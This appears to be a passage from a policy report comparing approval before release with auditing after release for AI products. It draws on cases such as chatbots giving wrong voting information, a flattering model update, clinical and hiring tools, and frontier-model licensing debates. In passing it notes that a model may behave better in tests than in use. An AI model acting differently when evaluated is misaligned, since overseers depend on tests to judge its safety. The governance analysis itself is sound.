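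Suppose an illness normally affects 10 people in a million each week, and 40 people report it in the week after a million vaccinations. Even if many other cases go unreported, 40 is already four times the expected number and worth investigating.

The same reasoning could work for AI. Dai and colleagues imagine a nonprofit that collects reports from people who applied for loans at one bank. If financially healthy Black applicants reported refusals unusually often, the nonprofit could gather evidence for a discrimination case. A hospital could similarly collect reports about software that writes notes of doctors' appointments, and might learn that the software tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule.

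However, an outside organization would need to know how many people used a system as well as how many complained. Forty reports about a loan program would be more worrying if 100 people had applied than if 100,000 had, and the bank has that number. People who feel mistreated are also more likely to report, and a campaign could produce hundreds of reports in a day. A law could require companies to disclose how many people used a system and to respond when the number of reports passes a set level. The organization should choose that level in advance, so that neither it nor the company can change it after seeing the reports.

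### How much an outsider can see

Auditors' conclusions depend heavily on their access. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish internal teams, who can examine the model and its training data, from outside researchers, who usually can only send the model questions and study its answers. Regulators and auditors hired by a company tend to have a level of access between these two. The people with the most access are also the least independent, so it helps to have several kinds of auditor.

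An auditor with access to a system still needs a standard for what counts as a fault. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. The program's developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both descriptions can be correct, so COMPAS could pass or fail an audit depending on which definition of fairness the auditor used. A regulator should therefore choose the definition before the audit and say what will happen if the system fails it.

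Some faults are much simpler to judge. In the fall of 2026, before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in November that 14% of the answers the chatbots gave in October were wrong or out of date. Claude got about one in three wrong, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven received the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

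The testers needed no special access, because anyone can ask a chatbot when the polls close and compare the answer with an official website. They also didn't have to wait for someone to be harmed. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer may blame herself, and a correction after election day would come too late for her to vote.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers, not the product ordinary users see. That is a fair objection to the testers' method, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Other companies also build products on the developer interface, so wrong answers there can reach voters too. Anthropic could help settle such disputes by telling testers in advance which safeguards apply to each version.

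Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. A single check before release wouldn't have been enough for any of these products, because voting rules differ between states and can change shortly before an election. Both the companies and an outside group could ask the same questions every week and check the answers against official sources. The nonprofit can check whether Copilot has improved by asking it the October questions again, with the answers updated for the next election.

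## Which deployment decisions suit which check

Asking chatbots about voting rules every week is a good check because anyone can spot a wrong answer and the company can correct it before most people vote. Few products are this easy to check. The answers to five questions explain most of the differences between the cases so far and can also guide decisions about new products.

1. Can anyone foresee the harm clearly enough to test for it?
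2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Will anyone notice it?
4. How fast does it spread?
5. Does the person who decides answer for delay as well as for harm?

| Case | Foreseeable? | Reversible? | Who noticed | Spread | Decision-maker mainly answered for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger's gene therapy trial | Yes, from earlier reactions | No | Researchers, who continued | One volunteer at a time | Harm |
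| Vioxx | Only with a very large trial | No | A later trial, after five years | Nationwide, over years | Harm |
| Epic's sepsis model | Yes, with a local test | Not for missed patients | Outside researchers | Hundreds of hospitals | Delay |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Mostly, within days | Users, at once | All users within two days | Delay |
| Grok's altered photographs | Yes | No | Users and victims | Very fast | Delay |
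| New York hiring tools | Yes | Rarely | Almost nobody | Many employers | Little of either |

Review before release is most useful when a harm is foreseeable and permanent, as with Grok, and much less useful when nobody has imagined the harm. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, recall that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. A small release is a good way to discover unforeseen harms that are reversible. When an unforeseen harm is permanent, neither kind of check helps much, and the best protection is to limit what the product can do and how many people it reaches.

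The damage from a fault depends on how long it goes unnoticed as well as how quickly it hurts people, so speed matters less than it seems. A fault that hurts 1,000 people a day and is found after four days hurts 4,000 people. Faults in hiring software are more like one that hurts ten people a day and goes unnoticed for three years, which hurts about 11,000.

Regulators may not hear of a fault even when the company notices it. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. The company has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. One possible reason is that the law is unclear about which incidents companies must report.

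The fifth question is which checker should decide. Review boards are held responsible for harm and companies mostly for delay, and the law does little to correct either bias. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked why nobody can sue a review board for deaths caused by blocking research, and the blog's author did not know. Another reader pointed out that law in English-speaking countries treats harming someone very differently from failing to help. This distinction protects a reviewer who delays a good product.

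### Eight decisions

| Decision | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Publishing a frontier model's weights | Outside review, after a period of hosted access |
| Releasing a model with dangerous biological or hacking ability | Outside review |
| Opening a product to children | Outside review, with a short deadline |
| Using one hiring or lending tool at many firms | Outside audit before first use, then every year |
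| Using a clinical tool in a new hospital | Test on that hospital's patients, then monitoring |
| Letting an agent spend money or send messages | Release with limits; review before raising them |
| Changing a model's tone | Company tests and staged release |
| Routine updates | Automated tests, monitoring and rollback |

### Decisions that need permission first

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. A company that waits can still publish the weights later, so it makes sense to offer the model through its own computers first. Schuett and colleagues note that this lets a company check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse the model. With GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI published smaller versions first, planning to release larger ones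 only if it saw no meaningful misuse. The weakness of this approach is that a small model may be harmless simply because it can't do what the large one can.

This placement is contestable. Open weights let universities and small firms study and adapt a model without a large company's permission, and a strict review would strengthen the companies that keep their weights private. If a similar model is already public, blocking another prevents little harm, so reviewers should ask what the new model adds to what people can already download. Safeguards that survived retraining would make a lighter check reasonable, but Carpenter and Ezell treat how well such methods can work as an open question.

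Models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities should also have outside review, because the harm could be permanent and testers know roughly what to look for. A head start helps trusted partners prepare for a hacking model, but it offers much less protection against a new disease, because a vaccine takes far longer to make than a software fix. For biology, it is therefore better to restrict the dangerous answers, which few legitimate users need, and require reviewers to test that restriction.

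The result that would stop a release also has to be clear. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers won't release a model that crosses a danger threshold, while others use thresholds to decide which extra safeguards to add. The second approach wrongly blocks fewer releases but depends on the safeguards working. Developers also often leave out a safety margin. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 on a test of hacking ability and a model scores 40. If better instructions could plausibly add 15 points, the company should act as if the model had crossed the threshold. In aviation, by contrast, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

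The main reason to review children's products before release is that the harm might otherwise go unnoticed. A child may not recognize bad advice or may hide a conversation from her parents, and some of the harm can't be undone. The likely faults, such as sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and emotional dependence, are also well known, so a reviewer can test for them. But if children are already using the adult version, blocking a safer children's version doesn't protect them. A reviewer should therefore compare the new product with what children would use otherwise, and should have to decide quickly. Good evidence that an age check kept children out of the adult version would justify a longer review.

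### Decisions that need a test where the tool will be used

A hiring tool can do more damage when many firms share it. Suppose ten employers each independently reject half of their applicants. Someone who applies to all ten has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same tool, with the same scores and cutoff, the chance is 1 in 2. The same arithmetic applies to a borrower whose local banks all use the same program.

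Approving the underlying general-purpose model would reveal little about this risk. Raman and colleagues argue that researchers still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in later uses. An outside auditor should therefore test the finished tool on an employer's own applicants, before first use and every year after. Raman and colleagues do not prescribe a fixed result for general-purpose models, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because fairness depends on context. That objection is weaker for a hiring tool, whose context is known. A small shop that hires twice a year has too few applicants for a useful audit and could rely on combined data from similar employers. A tool used by most of an industry should undergo something closer to approval.

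A clinical tool needs a local test for similar reasons. Raman and colleagues note that programs for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, are often more accurate on lighter skin, so a good result in one city may not hold in another. The test need not take long. Suppose a sepsis tool's maker claims it catches 80% of cases, but it would catch only 33% at the new hospital. In a sample of 100 past sepsis cases from that hospital, the tool would probably catch between 24 and 42, far fewer than the 80 the maker's claim implies. At the rate of sepsis in the Michigan study, about 1,500 past hospital stays would include 100 cases.

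Small hospitals may lack the staff to run such a test, and a strict rule could deny their patients a useful tool. Several hospitals could share a testing team. They could also start using a tool immediately if it had already performed well in many different hospitals, with staff checking its early results.

### Decisions to release and watch

An agent that buys things or writes to people can make mistakes no tester has thought of, but its maker can limit the damage. Suppose a million people each let an agent make one $50 purchase a day. If one purchase in 10,000 is wrong, the daily loss is $5,000, which the company can refund. If an attacker finds a trick that works on every copy of the agent, the loss could reach $50 million in a day. A spending cap deals well with the first problem but not the second, so the company also needs a way to stop all purchases at once, for example when many agents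 suddenly start paying the same unfamiliar seller.

A message can't be taken back once someone has read it, but an AI agent can hold it for a few minutes before sending it, or ask before writing to a new person. With these limits, it seems reasonable to release the agent first and audit it afterward. Someone outside the product team should review any plan to remove the limits or to allow actions that are hard to reverse, such as bank transfers. Review before the first release would also be justified if attackers regularly took control of agents despite the limits.

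The right check for a change in tone is harder to choose. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update quickly, and requiring outside approval for every change of style would be far too slow. The company's own tests should be enough if they cover known problems, include measures other than users' approval, and can block a launch. But some of the harm to distressed users was private and lasting, so a product sold as a companion or for emotional support should get an outside review before a major change of personality.

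Routine updates suit the lightest check, much like changes under an FDA change control plan. The main difficulty is deciding which updates are routine, since the team that wants to launch usually makes that call. Small changes can also add up. If a company allows any update that raises the error rate by no more than 2% of its previous value, fifty such updates could make the rate 2.7 times as high. The company should compare each update with the last version it fully tested as well as with the version being replaced.

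### The case for approval by default

Supporters of approval for AI usually take drug regulation as their example. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on interviews with 20 experts and published research, concludes that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous. Thousands of products may depend on one model, so a single fault could spread through all of them.

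The institute therefore wants developers to prove a model is safe before they may sell it. High-risk uses would need a second approval, where possible from agencies that already know the field. Outside auditors would take part, and regulators could demand evidence directly. If a model later proved harmful, developers and the websites that host it would have to restrict or withdraw it. The institute also wants a regulator with resources like those of aviation or nuclear regulators. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, for example, had more than 1,000 staff.

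AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains why the timing matters. A rich company can treat fines as an ordinary business expense, but a drug maker earns nothing from a drug until the FDA approves it, so the agency has the most influence just before the drug goes on sale. AI Now also values the evidence that approval produces, and wants developers to show that their products are effective as well as safe. Evidence of effectiveness matters because a tool like Epic's can do harm even if it never malfunctions.

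Auditing products after release also leaves the hardest work to those with the least money. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that victims often need public attention to get redress, and that enforcement usually comes too late to repair the harm. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* says that voluntary promises are not enough, since companies have already broken some of theirs.

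The two institutes disagree, however, about what should require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants approval for both general-purpose models and their high-risk uses. AI Now thinks drug-style review suits finished products best, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. It suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide for such models. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

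Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee in 2023 for an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. His company's complaint three years later about limits on GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily contradict this, since he had asked for published standards and independent audits. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for an approval system like the FDA's.

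### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. A regulator makes a company run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Each power strengthens the other, because a company that needs permission has a reason to test properly. The company also has a reason to behave well after approval if it will soon bring the same regulator another product.

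This works for drugs because a drug is easy to identify, its trials are hard to hide, and doctors know many of the ways it can injure people. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly.

- Retraining or new tools can change what a model does, so it is unclear when a modified model needs new approval.
- Testers can't attach reliable probabilities to harms that have never happened, and a model may behave better in tests than in use.
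- Some developers may not announce a new model, although training one usually takes so much computing power that data centers could detect it.
- A refusal in one country does not bind developers in another.

Staffing is another gap. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, whereas Anthropic's embedded assessors from METR number six.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. The FDA began in 1906 with the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale, and gained the power to veto new ones decades later, after crises and advances in science. AI regulators could learn in the same way, starting with registration and incident reports. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach may fail for the worst risks, since a society might not recover from the disaster it would learn from. Those risks may need strict rules from the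 start. Europe once approved drugs on weaker evidence than the United States but later moved toward the American standard, so countries don't always compete to have the weakest rules.

### The case for release by default

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, makes a democratic argument for acting later. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because people should first form a view and officials should then respond to it. Ball takes the risk of AI being used to develop biological weapons seriously and thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. But he argues that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement and help bring about the future they were meant to prevent.

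The history of ethics boards gives this worry some support, since the Common Rule went more than 25 years without a major revision. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, warn that licensing would lead to "technological stagnation" and make the United States lose its lead. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Lorica prefers to apply existing laws to each industry's use of AI. He sees some sense in making developers evaluate a model before using it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had passed.

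Under this approach, anyone may release a product, and lawsuits and audits address any harm afterward. Legislators don't need to define a dangerous model in advance. By Shavell's conditions, the approach suits a case like Jake Moffatt's but fails job applicants who never learn why they were rejected. Causation is also hard to prove when several companies contributed to a product, so the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the law to specify how they share liability.

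Unpredictable verdicts are another weakness. In a discussion of medical trials, Astral Codex Ten argues that a jury facing an injured patient can't easily distinguish a careful doctor who was unlucky from a careless one. Companies that fear such verdicts may create their own slow approval systems, which would cause the same delays as prior review but lack an independent reviewer.

### Where the two sides disagree

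The two positions are fairly close on finished products such as medical software. AI Now would check products where people use them, and Lorica would apply the rules of each industry, some of which already require approval. They disagree more sharply about general-purpose models, and that disagreement rests on three questions.

The most important question is whether society can tolerate learning from the first serious accident. It can for a misquoted airfare but perhaps not for an engineered disease, so a sensible default for one is little guide to the other. The second question is who should lose when the evidence is unclear, since requiring approval makes the developer wait while allowing release puts the risk on the public. The third is whether a bad rule is harder to reverse than a bad product. Ball's concern about locking in mistakes is a good reason to give rules an expiry date, but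 a weak reason to publish a dangerous model's weights, because publication is also permanent.

Some recent proposals avoid choosing between approving models and policing uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large AI developers as companies. Regulators would not need to decide whether each retrained version was a new model. They could also examine a developer's conduct before release, which model approval and use policing both tend to neglect. This approach would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

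The break-ins during testing in 2026, whose targets included the AI company Hugging Face and government websites, made that neglect much harder to defend. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific rules for AI experiments. This oversight would be closer to the work of an ethics board than to the FDA's approval of a finished drug.

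American policy has not settled on either default. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball works, called the voluntary US testing order a licensing system in practice after the government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In early July, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because a government can block products without a licensing law.

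Softer arrangements are also under discussion. California, New York and Illinois base their laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that industry and government might agree on a body like FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to police stockbrokers under government supervision. In October, the White House and leading AI companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) mostly welcomes it as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thinks it leaves important questions open.

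### Mixed designs and how they fail

Most practical proposals combine the two checks. A staged release gives early warning while limiting the damage, but it works better for products with many users. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, a trial on 1% of 500 million users should produce about 50 cases, while a trial on 1% of 50,000 users will almost certainly produce none. Trials also miss slow harms and attackers who wait for the full release, and a company may widen access on a fixed schedule regardless of the results.

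Withdrawal triggers agreed in advance address that last problem. A company might promise to restore the old version if serious complaints doubled. But a trigger is useless if nobody watches for it. One clinical researcher told Astral Codex Ten about a drug trial in which an abnormal liver test required a second test within 48 hours. At one site, nobody had looked at the results for six months, and patients kept receiving the drug. The site's ethics board had taken six months longer than most to approve the study, but when it learned of the failure, it only acknowledged the report. Software can enforce some triggers. For the rest, someone outside the product team needs access to the data and the power to act.

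Early approval in return for later evidence has a similar weakness. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

Limiting review to a list of high-risk changes saves time, but the list tends to grow. A worker at a large technology company told Astral Codex Ten that every failed launch leads to a new procedure and nobody has a reason to remove old ones. He had spent months trying to launch a simple feature that dozens of people could block over details such as the color of a button. To limit this growth, each item could expire after two years unless reviewers showed that checking it had caught a real problem. The list can also omit risky changes, so reviewers should examine a random sample of changes not on it.

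Automatic approval after a deadline puts pressure on slow reviewers. The first human trials of a new drug, for example, may begin 30 days after the company applies to the FDA unless the agency objects. But an overworked reviewer may let a bad product through, refuse it on the last day to be safe, or ask another question to restart the waiting period. Automatic approval is reasonable for a change that the company can reverse. For published weights or dangerous biological abilities, a missed deadline should instead send the decision to a second reviewer, who would have to give reasons for any further delay.

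Appeals can correct mistaken refusals, which researchers usually can't challenge when an ethics board makes them. But only rejected applicants have a reason to appeal, so the process doesn't correct mistaken approvals. Outsiders with evidence of danger should be able to appeal too. Appeals also favor organizations with money and lawyers. Simon Whitney, the critic of ethics boards, told Astral Codex Ten that a friend in gene therapy had no trouble with the boards because her company had standard procedures they accepted. He worries about small, unfunded projects, which don't have that help.

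Publishing decisions would let outsiders judge the reviewers. Whitney says no national database lists the experiments that boards have refused, and he knows of no board that keeps such a record. If AI reviewers published their reasons, companies could learn from earlier cases and researchers could compare similar decisions. But reviewers might write defensively, and a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers. Reviewers could publish the outcome and length of the review immediately, and the technical reasons after the company has fixed the fault.

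An error budget deals most directly with excessive caution. Another Astral Codex Ten reader describes how Google uses one for its software. Managers decide how much failure is acceptable, and reliability engineers must keep failures from rising above that level or falling too far below it. For example, a service that may be unavailable 0.1% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes a month. If it has hardly failed, the engineers are probably being too careful and should release changes faster.

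A regulator could do something similar for products whose failures are minor and fairly common. Suppose it approves 1,000 chatbots a year and accepts ten failures that cost customers money. If its standards allowed ten a year on average, three or fewer would occur by chance in only about 1% of years. A result that low would suggest that reviewers were blocking too much. But companies might also have improved their products, or customers might have missed the failures. The regulator could check for missed failures by secretly planting a few faults, as GAO did with its gel. It would also need political support, because officials would be reluctant to tell a legislature that too few products had failed.

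Error budgets don't work for catastrophes. If a regulator accepts one disaster in 1,000 years, standards that allow exactly that much risk will almost certainly produce ten years without a disaster, so a clean record can't show that reviewers are too cautious. Regulators could instead count near misses, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wants companies to disclose. But they would have to judge how many near misses correspond to one disaster, and nobody has the data to do that for frontier models yet.
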